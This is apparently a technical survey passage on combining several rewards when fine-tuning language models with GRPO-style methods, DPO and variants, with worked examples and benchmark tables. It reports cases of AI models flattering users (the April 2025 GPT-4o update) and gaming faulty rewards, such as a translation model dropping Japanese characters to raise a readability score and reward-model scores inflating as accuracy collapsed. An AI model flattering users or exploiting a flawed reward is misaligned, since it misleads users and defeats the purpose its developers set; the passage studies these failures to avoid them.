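Suppose the tutor's replies pass the check half the time, so the check's reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent of the check. If the company adds the two rewards with equal weights, their variances also add, and the total has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06. Each reward's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by the total's, which is 0.24 for the check and 0.97 for the preference score.

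The table repeats the calculation for a 5% pass rate and for a third independent reward, also with a standard deviation of 2. All the weights are 1.

| Rewards in the sum | Check | Preference | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed 50% of the time, preference | 0.24 | 0.97 | |
| Check passed 5% of the time, preference | 0.11 | 0.99 | |
| Check passed 50% of the time, preference, third reward | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
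| Check passed 5% of the time, preference, third reward | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If an update could change the probability of each response separately, in proportion to its advantage, a small step would change a reward's average by the covariance between that reward and the advantage. A correlation of 0.24 therefore means that the pass rate rises 24% as fast as it would if the check were the only reward. Adding the third reward cuts this to 17%, even though the check's weight stays the same.

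Individual comparisons also become less reliable. If the preference scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen failing reply gets a higher total than a randomly chosen passing one 36% of the time. Adding the third reward raises this to 40% if its scores also follow a bell curve.

To give the check as much influence as the preference score, the company would need to give it a weight of 4 when half the replies pass and about 9 when 5% pass. Therefore, no fixed weight can keep the balance constant as the model improves.

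*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general formula for large groups. The formula adds the reward's covariances with the other rewards, so objectives strengthen each other when they are positively correlated and weaken each other when they conflict. In the two-reward example with a 50% pass rate, the update would lower the pass rate if the correlation between check and preference were below −0.25.

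A reward's spread also includes noise. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, a policy chooses among 50 options and receives three rewards with very different amounts of noise. On average the three rewards rank the options in the same order, so the objectives don't conflict. GRPO still improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the advantage. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them solved the problem.

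The same researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers gave both rewards the same spread, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time. In a similar test with another model, fixed scales measured before training also prevented the collapse, which suggests that the scale of the rewards is what matters.

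Giving one reward too much influence did harm partly because that reward was faulty and the model could exploit it. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese. Adding a large penalty for such outputs cut the share to 1.2% and brought GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% of the version with equal spreads.

Rescaling rewards to equal spreads is a sensible starting point, but it also sets a priority by giving each objective equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues note that this is wrong if one objective is safety and another is style, or if one reward model is less reliable. Adding weights after the rescaling doesn't always fix the problem. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on short answers barely changed how often a model exceeded its length limit, because the limit was so much easier to meet than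 correctness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI was already training its models on a weighted set of signals that covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

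The tests before release didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in A/B tests, where others kept the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and chose to launch. A test of whether users like a model is also poorly suited to detecting training that overemphasises being liked.

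The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which adding a reward reduces the influence of the first without changing its weight, but that does not show that this happened in the update. OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It gives no weights or spreads, and no results from a model trained without the thumbs signal. That signal may have encouraged flattery directly, and OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some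 cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The effect of such a weight depends on how much measured satisfaction varies between responses.

OpenAI gave stronger evidence about a later, less harmful problem, in which its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) compares training outputs for the same task with and without these words. The reward for a "Nerdy" personality tended to favour the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. A similar comparison of flattering and candid answers would show whether the thumbs reward favoured flattery, but not how much it influenced the total reward.

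The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another signal that OpenAI added for its next generation of models, a sycophancy score used as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

### Letting the check decide first

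A developer who trusts one signal more than another can build that into the reward. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hybrid Reinforcement* with HERO, a method that combines a maths checker and a reward model. They first tested both kinds of signal on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based checker recognised 68% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With a low threshold, the reward model recognised 92% of the correct answers, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

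HERO therefore separates the responses to each prompt into those that pass the checker and those that fail. Within each set, it gives every response a position u, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

- −α + 2αu for a response that fails,
- 1 − β + 2βu for a response that passes.

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1 for the others. Suppose two failing answers have reward-model scores of 6 and 2, and two passing answers have scores of 3 and 1. Adding 1 for passing the check gives totals of 6, 2, 4 and 2, so a failing answer ranks first. With α = β = 0.1, HERO gives them 0.1, −0.1, 1.1 and 0.9. Shifting or stretching all the reward-model scores leaves u unchanged, so their offset and scale no longer matter.

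The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easily checked problems. The table shows average accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, checker's weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
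| Sum, checker's weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, checker's weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

No weighted sum did much better than the checker alone, and moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 changed little. HERO did clearly better, averaging 66.3% on HardVerify-Math and a second hard-to-check benchmark, against 57.1% for the checker alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone. Part of the gain comes from a step that gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely. Without that step, HERO still scored 60.8% on the easily checked benchmarks. Comparing HERO with a weighted sum whose reward-model scores had a similarly narrow range would show how much of the remaining gain comes from separating the two sets.

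Most of the benefit came from grading the failing responses. Using reward-model scores only among these responses raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. This probably helped because some of the "failures" are right answers that the checker didn't recognise, and because a group in which every response fails would otherwise provide no training signal.

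In such a group, however, the reward model alone determines the advantages, and the narrow range does not make them smaller. GRPO divides the small differences by their own small standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as in any other group. This could be risky, because when Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. Training with HERO on hard-to-check problems did not cause such a collapse, but its lead over the reward model was smaller, at 56.8% to 55.1% on the easily checked benchmarks.

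HERO assumes that any response that passes is better than any that fails. That is reasonable for a maths checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer, although a right answer that it rejects can't earn more than α. It is less reasonable for a programming tutor whose unit tests have gaps, because a wrong program that passes gets at least 1 − β, however low the reward model scores it.

*G3PO* (2026) gives the check the same priority. Its second signal, from a process reward model that scores the individual steps of a solution, only ranks responses that the check treats alike. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the two signals under GRPO beat each signal alone on only one maths benchmark, GSM8K, which was the easiest. Putting the check first improved results on every benchmark.

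### Making a sum behave like "and"

An earlier remedy, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, gives neither signal priority. It treats each objective as a yes-or-no question: would a person prefer this response to a chosen reference response? By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of a yes on objective i is σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ), where rᵢʳᵉᶠ is the score of the reference response to the same prompt. The prompt's offset is in both scores, so it cancels. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of a yes on every objective is the product of these probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

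u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙʳᵉᶠ)

When u is the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ · p^(1/β), where p is the probability of a yes on every objective. Adding the transformed scores therefore works like a logical "and".

Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both of two objectives with one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Measured from the reference, the first response's raw scores are 2.2 and 2.2, and the second's are −0.2 and 4.6. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so the responses tie under a plain sum. The products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so training with the transformed scores at β = 1 raises the first response's probability, relative to the second's, by a factor of 1.8.

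Giving the rewards equal spreads would not achieve this. *RVPO* (2026) points out that an average of rescaled rewards still lets a high score on one objective make up for failure on another. With the product, a response that has a 45% chance on one objective cannot score above 45% overall.

The transformation also reduces the gain from improving an already very good response. At β = 1, an increase from 99% to 99.9% on one objective makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one. This limits the incentive to pursue very high scores, where a reward model is least reliable.

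The reference scores set the priorities instead of the weights. A lower reference for harmlessness makes that objective easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on both objectives. They set the harmlessness reference at the median score of the model's earlier responses and the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile. They counted a response as a success if it beat the earlier model's median on both objectives. By this measure, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, and its lead grew as the model moved further from its starting point. The same held when the researchers left the model unchanged and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples, so the advantage doesn't depend on the training algorithm. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying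 the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse.

The method assumes that each reward model gives a meaningful probability near the reference, and treats only its very high scores as unreliable. Xing's argument casts doubt on that assumption, because if raters seldom notice a serious mistake, a reply that contains it will still get a fairly high probability. The independence assumption can also fail. Raters who like a friendly tone may judge a reply both more helpful and more harmless because of it, and the product then counts the tone twice. A unit test doesn't fit into the product directly, since a failure would have probability 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The company would first have to estimate how often a program that fails its tests is still correct.

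## How summing rewards discards detail before the update

Rescaling changes how much each reward counts in a total, but you still can't tell from the total which rewards a response earned. A correct but long answer and a wrong but short one can both score 1. GRPO then divides by the spread of the totals, which also removes information about how much the responses differed. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which normalises each reward before adding. GDPO recovers less of the lost detail than its developers suggest, and it can amplify noise, but it has beaten GRPO in several experiments.

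### Two replies and two checks

Suppose the programming tutor writes two replies to one prompt. A reply gets one point if its code passes the tests and one point if it is short. The first reply gets neither point and the second gets both. GRPO then works in three steps:

1. It adds each reply's points, which gives totals of 0 and 2.
2. It subtracts the group's mean of 1, which leaves −1 and +1.
3. It divides by the group's standard deviation of 1.41, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71.

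If the second reply gets only one point, the totals are 0 and 1, the deviations are −0.5 and +0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same result. Liu and colleagues argue that a reply meeting both goals should produce a stronger signal than a reply meeting one, and they describe the problem as different reward combinations collapsing into identical advantages.

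A group of two exaggerates the problem. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so any two unequal scores normalize to −0.71 and +0.71, even when there is only one reward. In larger groups, GRPO keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, so totals of 0, 1 and 2 normalize to −1, 0 and +1. It still loses the overall size of the differences and how much each reward contributed to each total.

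### Normalising before adding

GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward k and then adds them:

Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ

Aᵢ = w₁·Aᵢ₁ + … + wₙ·Aᵢₙ

Here meanₖ and stdₖ are the mean and standard deviation of reward k among the responses to one prompt. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same method up to this point four months earlier. GDPO finally normalises the sums Aᵢ across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this last step.

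The table compares the two methods on pairs of replies, with equal weights and before the batch step.

| Points earned by the two replies | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither; one | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither; both | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One; both | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Tests only; short only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO gives a reply that earns both points twice as large an advantage when the other reply earns none as when it earns one. But if one reply earns only the point for passing the tests and the other earns only the point for being short, each gets +0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other. These cancel, so both replies have zero advantage, just as they do when the rewards are summed first.

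With equal weights, GDPO loses such differences in a three-response example where Liu and colleagues say it would give non-zero advantages. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. The first reward's normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second's are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so they add up to zero for every response. The separate advantages are non-zero, but the update uses only their sum. The same thing happens in a group of any size when two pass-or-fail rewards add up to 1 for every response, because each reward's normalised values are then the negatives of the other's. Unequal weights would preserve the differences, but they would do so under GRPO too.

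With three rewards, GDPO can give different advantages to replies that have equal totals. Suppose each of four replies earns one point: two earn the first reward, one earns the second and one earns the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. GDPO gives −0.13 to the two replies that earned the first reward and +0.13 to the other two. The other two get a higher advantage only because fewer replies earned their rewards, which may have nothing to do with how much those rewards matter.

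Written in terms of the raw rewards, GDPO's sum is

Aᵢ = (w₁/std₁)·(rᵢ₁ − mean₁) + … + (wₙ/stdₙ)·(rᵢₙ − meanₙ)

For any one prompt, GDPO is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. The PRISM paper, which presents a method for keeping objectives separate inside one model, objects on this basis that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, address the cancellation by leaving some responses out of the update. For each response they divide the size of the weighted sum by the sum of the sizes of its parts:

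|w₁·Aᵢ₁ + … + wₙ·Aᵢₙ| / (|w₁·Aᵢ₁| + … + |wₙ·Aᵢₙ|)

The ratio is 1 if all the rewards agree about the response and 0 if they cancel completely. Responses with a ratio below a threshold drop out, and prompts that lose many responses count for less. This makes the remaining updates more consistent, and the researchers report better results than GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety. But filtering can't recover what the model could have learned from a response whose signals cancel completely, since that response already had no effect on the update.

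### What the mapping proof establishes

The examples so far use pass-or-fail rewards, but *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for rewards that can take any value. If the rest of the group is held fixed, a response's rewards affect its deviation from the group mean and the group's standard deviation only through their weighted total s. The response's advantage is therefore a function f(s), and every combination of rewards with the same total gives the same advantage. With equal weights, for example, an image caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for fluency gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.3 and 0.9.

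If each reward is normalised separately, the advantage is instead w₁·f₁(r₁) + … + wₙ·fₙ(rₙ), where each function takes only one of the response's rewards. Swapping the two scores then usually changes the advantage.

The proof shows that GRPO maps many combinations of rewards to the same advantage and that GDPO generally groups them differently, but it doesn't show that GDPO avoids such a mapping. Any method that smoothly turns several continuous rewards into one number must give many combinations the same number.

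Liu and colleagues measure the improvement by counting the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce. GDPO can produce more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of responses or rewards. But this count doesn't measure useful information, since adding a little random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

### When a small spread becomes a large advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a reward more weight when nearly all responses get the same score. Suppose the tutor writes 16 replies, and eight pass the tests, including the only long one. GDPO gives the long reply +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total advantage of −2.78, while each short reply that fails the tests gets −0.72. The update pushes against the correct long reply almost four times as hard as against a wrong short one. Under GRPO, both kinds of reply have a total reward of 1, so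 both get an advantage of −0.85. GDPO's result makes sense if the length limit is strict, but not if brevity is only a mild preference.

The same division enlarges noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's contribution to the update. All else being equal, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound. The result is for GRPO with one reward, but GDPO does the same division separately for each reward, including any the model has almost finished learning.

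*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. The model has nearly mastered the first reward, so its scores differ only by random amounts of up to 0.05. On the second reward, one response stands out. Normalising turns the random differences on the first reward into −1.41 and +1.41, and gives the standout response 1.73 on the second. If the standout response also got −1.41 by chance on the first reward, its total is about 0.32. A response that got +1.41 by chance but did not stand out on the second reward totals about 0.84 and ranks first.

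SAW (stage-aware weighting) weights each reward by how much it still varies. At every training step, it computes each reward's *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the whole batch and sets the weights in proportion. A reward with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.05. One with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43 has a coefficient of 1.7, so it gets 97% of the weight. SAW can weight raw rewards under GRPO or separate advantages under GDPO.

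The rule also gives more weight to rewards that the model seldom earns. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.23 at 95%. The low coefficient at 95% suits a formatting rule that the model has almost learned, but it suits a safety rule less well, because a model that breaks such a rule in 5% of its responses may still need a large correction. The coefficient also depends on the reward's zero point. A reward that can be negative needs a constant added first, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces its coefficient.

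### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by calling functions in other software. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. A format reward of 0 or 1 scored the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured how closely the calls matched the right ones. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

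| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and +0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. This change looks simpler than GDPO, and some developers already make it for other reasons, but in this experiment the model trained this way never learned the required format.

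The scales of the two rewards probably explain much of this. If half the responses in a group score 3 for correctness and half score −3, their advantages before division are ±3. If the responses differ only in format, and half are formatted correctly, the advantages are ±0.5, a sixth as large. GRPO's division makes them ±0.87 in both groups. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) offers a compatible explanation for the single-reward case, arguing that the division acts as an adaptive step size.

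He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a newer version of the leaderboard, with mixed results for GDPO:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| GDPO | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.0% | 36.6% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on the smaller model and lower on the larger one. SAW improved the score in all four cases, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. These scores are averages over four evaluations and don't show how much results vary between training runs, so such small differences are weak evidence. On summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1.

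SAW's clearer advantage is speed. It made each training step less than 3% longer, whereas the gradient-based weighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues made steps 159% to 189% longer in the same experiments and scored slightly lower on tool calling.

### Maths with a length limit

In the maths experiments, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for a correct answer with a reward for using at most 4,000 tokens, each worth 0 or 1. They trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, with accuracy first and the share of responses over the token limit second.

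| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both measures for all three models. However, both methods lower accuracy compared with the untrained model, by almost seven points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct under GDPO. Part of this trade-off probably comes from the task, since some difficult problems need long solutions.

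GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, by at most 0.9 points. The losses were on MATH and OlympiadBench for DeepSeek-R1-7B, and on AMC and Minerva for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains were largest for the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's kept rising.

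Both methods learned the easier goal first. They reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell under both. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO.

### Counting brevity only in correct answers

Lowering the weight on length is the obvious way to protect accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried four length weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They repeated the experiment with a *conditioned* reward, which gives the point for length only if the answer is also correct. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, followed by the share of responses over the length limit. Before this training, the model's average accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses were over the limit.

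| Length weight | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed almost nothing. Under GRPO, this is partly because of how advantages are normalised. If every answer in a group is wrong, the total rewards differ only because of length. Halving the length weight then halves both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and training favours short wrong answers as strongly as before. GDPO does not have this problem within a batch, but its results barely changed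 either, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that the length limit is too easy to meet.

The conditioned reward removes the incentive for short wrong answers. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a correct long answer scores 1, and a correct short one scores 1 plus the length weight, so a wrong short answer can no longer tie with a correct long one. With this reward, lowering the length weight led to more overlong responses under both methods and usually to higher accuracy, so the developer could use the weight to control the balance between length and accuracy.

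At every weight below 1.0, changing the reward raised accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did, although responses also became longer. GDPO still worked better with the conditioned reward than GRPO did. At a weight of 1.0, it matched GRPO's accuracy at 0.5, and 4.9% of its responses exceeded the limit, compared with 17.1% for GRPO.

Ye and colleagues use a similar condition when training a model to describe images, counting the reward for good writing only if a caption is between half and twice as long as a reference caption. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this rule and a gradual length penalty gave almost the same score for correctness and completeness (52.0 and 52.7), but the rule did better in head-to-head comparisons of captions. The lower limit was essential because short captions contain fewer mistakes, so without it the model could earn a high reward by saying less. When the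 researchers set only an upper limit, of three times the reference length, the average caption length fell from 131 to 80 and the score fell to 39.4, below the untrained model's 43.3.

### Coding with two and three rewards

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems, with one reward for the share of tests a program passes and a conditioned reward for response length. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, but it had slightly more overlong responses on two of them.

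With a third reward, for programs that run without errors, GDPO lost the accuracy gain it had in the two-reward experiment. Its pass rates were practically the same as GRPO's, ranging from 0.3 points lower to 0.7 higher. GDPO did better on the secondary goals, with fewer overlong responses on every benchmark (by 2.7 to 4.1 points) and fewer programs with errors (by 0.7 to 2.0 points).

### Tests by other researchers

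The strongest support from outside NVIDIA comes from Ye and colleagues' captioning experiment. With three equally weighted rewards, their full method scored 52.0 for correctness and completeness, while the version that summed the rewards before normalising scored 38.0. The summed version also did worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show why, because normalising each reward separately both changes which combinations of rewards look alike and evens out the rewards' influence. Fixed scales were enough to prevent a collapse in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment and might have been enough here too.

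In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on maths problems with a length limit. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, followed by the share of responses within the limit.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8%, 90.4% | 33.3%, 94.3% |
| Summed rewards | 39.0%, 96.4% | 46.3%, 98.7% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8%, 96.2% | 45.4%, 98.8% |
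| GDPO | 13.4%, 97.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2%, 99.9% | 47.5%, 99.9% |

GDPO's models kept to the limit but became much less accurate than they were before training. Separate normalisation alone caused no such collapse, which suggests that the cause was the batch step or how the researchers implemented it. When most groups have advantages near zero, the batch's spread is small, and dividing by it enlarges the few advantages that are not near zero. Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable, but they started from models already trained to reason or follow instructions, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from base models.

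*What Broke & Why* (2026) includes run logs for four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward that made secondary goals depend on correctness. It attributes two of the failures to separate normalisation diluting the main signal. Another variant was unstable, and one ran out of memory, so this wasn't a clean comparison.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on programming with seven rewards. The two methods' average pass rates differed by at most 0.2 points for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. The researchers' own method, CorrGRPO, scored highest at all four sizes, reaching 51.5% on the largest model.

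CorrGRPO keeps the plain sum of rewards and subtracts the group's mean as usual. It then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, instead of by the standard deviation of the totals. DVAO looks more like GDPO, because it normalises each reward separately, but it then multiplies each advantage by that reward's standard deviation. This undoes the normalisation. What remains is

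Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / (w₁·std₁ + … + wₙ·stdₙ)

where sᵢ is the ordinary weighted total. Under both methods, two responses to the same prompt with equal totals get equal advantages, just as they do under GRPO. Only the strength of each prompt's update changes. DVAO, for example, weakens the update when the rewards disagree about which responses are better, whereas GRPO rescales every group to the same spread.

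Neither method therefore recovers the detail about individual responses that GDPO was meant to keep, yet both beat GDPO in their developers' tests. Developers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, but these results suggest that the strength of each prompt's update matters at least as much as distinguishing responses with equal total rewards.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses double counting, another problem with summing rewards. If two of three rewards measure nearly the same quality, equal weights give that quality about two thirds of the total weight, and giving every reward the same spread doesn't change this. The paper's method removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. The researchers used it to train LongCat-Flash,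 a large language model, and report that writing and instruction following improved while reasoning and coding remained broadly competitive.

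## What pooling human preferences does to disagreement

A developer who adds up several rewards starts with a separate score for each, but human preference data may never have included separate scores. A rater who compares two replies usually records only which one is better, not which quality decided the choice. Once the developer pools labels from many raters, the data also doesn't show who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context* because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. When raters or criteria disagree, opposite labels partly cancel, and the majority's slight preferences can outweigh the minority's strong ones.

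### How opposite labels cancel in DPO

Suppose raters compare the tutor's corrected loop (A) with its hint (B), and a share q of them prefers A. Let h be the quantity inside the σ of DPO's loss:

h = β · log[π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)]

A label for A has the loss −log σ(h) and a label for B has the loss −log σ(−h), so the average is

L(h) = −q · log σ(h) − (1 − q) · log σ(−h)

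The slope of this function is σ(h) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(h) = q, which means

h = log(q/(1 − q))

If raters split evenly between two replies, h is 0 and the policy keeps the probability ratio it gave them before training, no matter how many labels the company collects.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so h = 0 and the slope is 0.5 − q. The slope is −0.5 if all raters prefer A and −0.1 if 60% do, so a 60/40 split produces an update one fifth as large as unanimous labels would. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) points out that every pair has the same strength, β/2, at this stage. So out of 100 labels, the 40 for B cancel 40 of the 60 for A, leaving the same update as 20 labels for A. If each pair has only one label, opposite preferences on similar pairs cancel only to the extent that those pairs affect the same parameters.

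A weak start doesn't mean a weak final effect. Solving for the policy gives

π(A | x)/π(B | x) = [π₀(A | x)/π₀(B | x)] · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

If the two replies were equally likely before training, a 60% majority for A makes A 1.5 times as likely as B when the KL penalty weight β is 1, but about 58 times as likely when β is 0.1. With a light penalty, the model therefore almost always gives the reply that a modest majority prefers.

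The same calculation applies when the developer keeps a separate loss for each criterion and the two criteria favour different replies. The weights then replace the vote shares, so q = α₁/(α₁ + α₂). Both losses are positive, and their gradients are equal and opposite only at h = 0, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* when they describe the two losses as negatives of each other.

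### Conflicts between criteria

Raters can split 60/40 between two replies for two different reasons. They may be answering different questions, with some choosing the clearer reply and others the one that teaches more. Or they may agree on which reply is clearer and which teaches more, but disagree on which quality matters more. Asking about each quality separately resolves the first kind of disagreement but only reveals the second, because the company still has to decide whose priorities to follow.

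Some of the disagreement is also noise, like the reversed choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters range gradually from more to less consistent, so removing a few unreliable ones would not eliminate the noise.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often helpfulness and a second criterion favour different responses, excluding ties. Humans scored the HelpSteer responses, and GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback ones.

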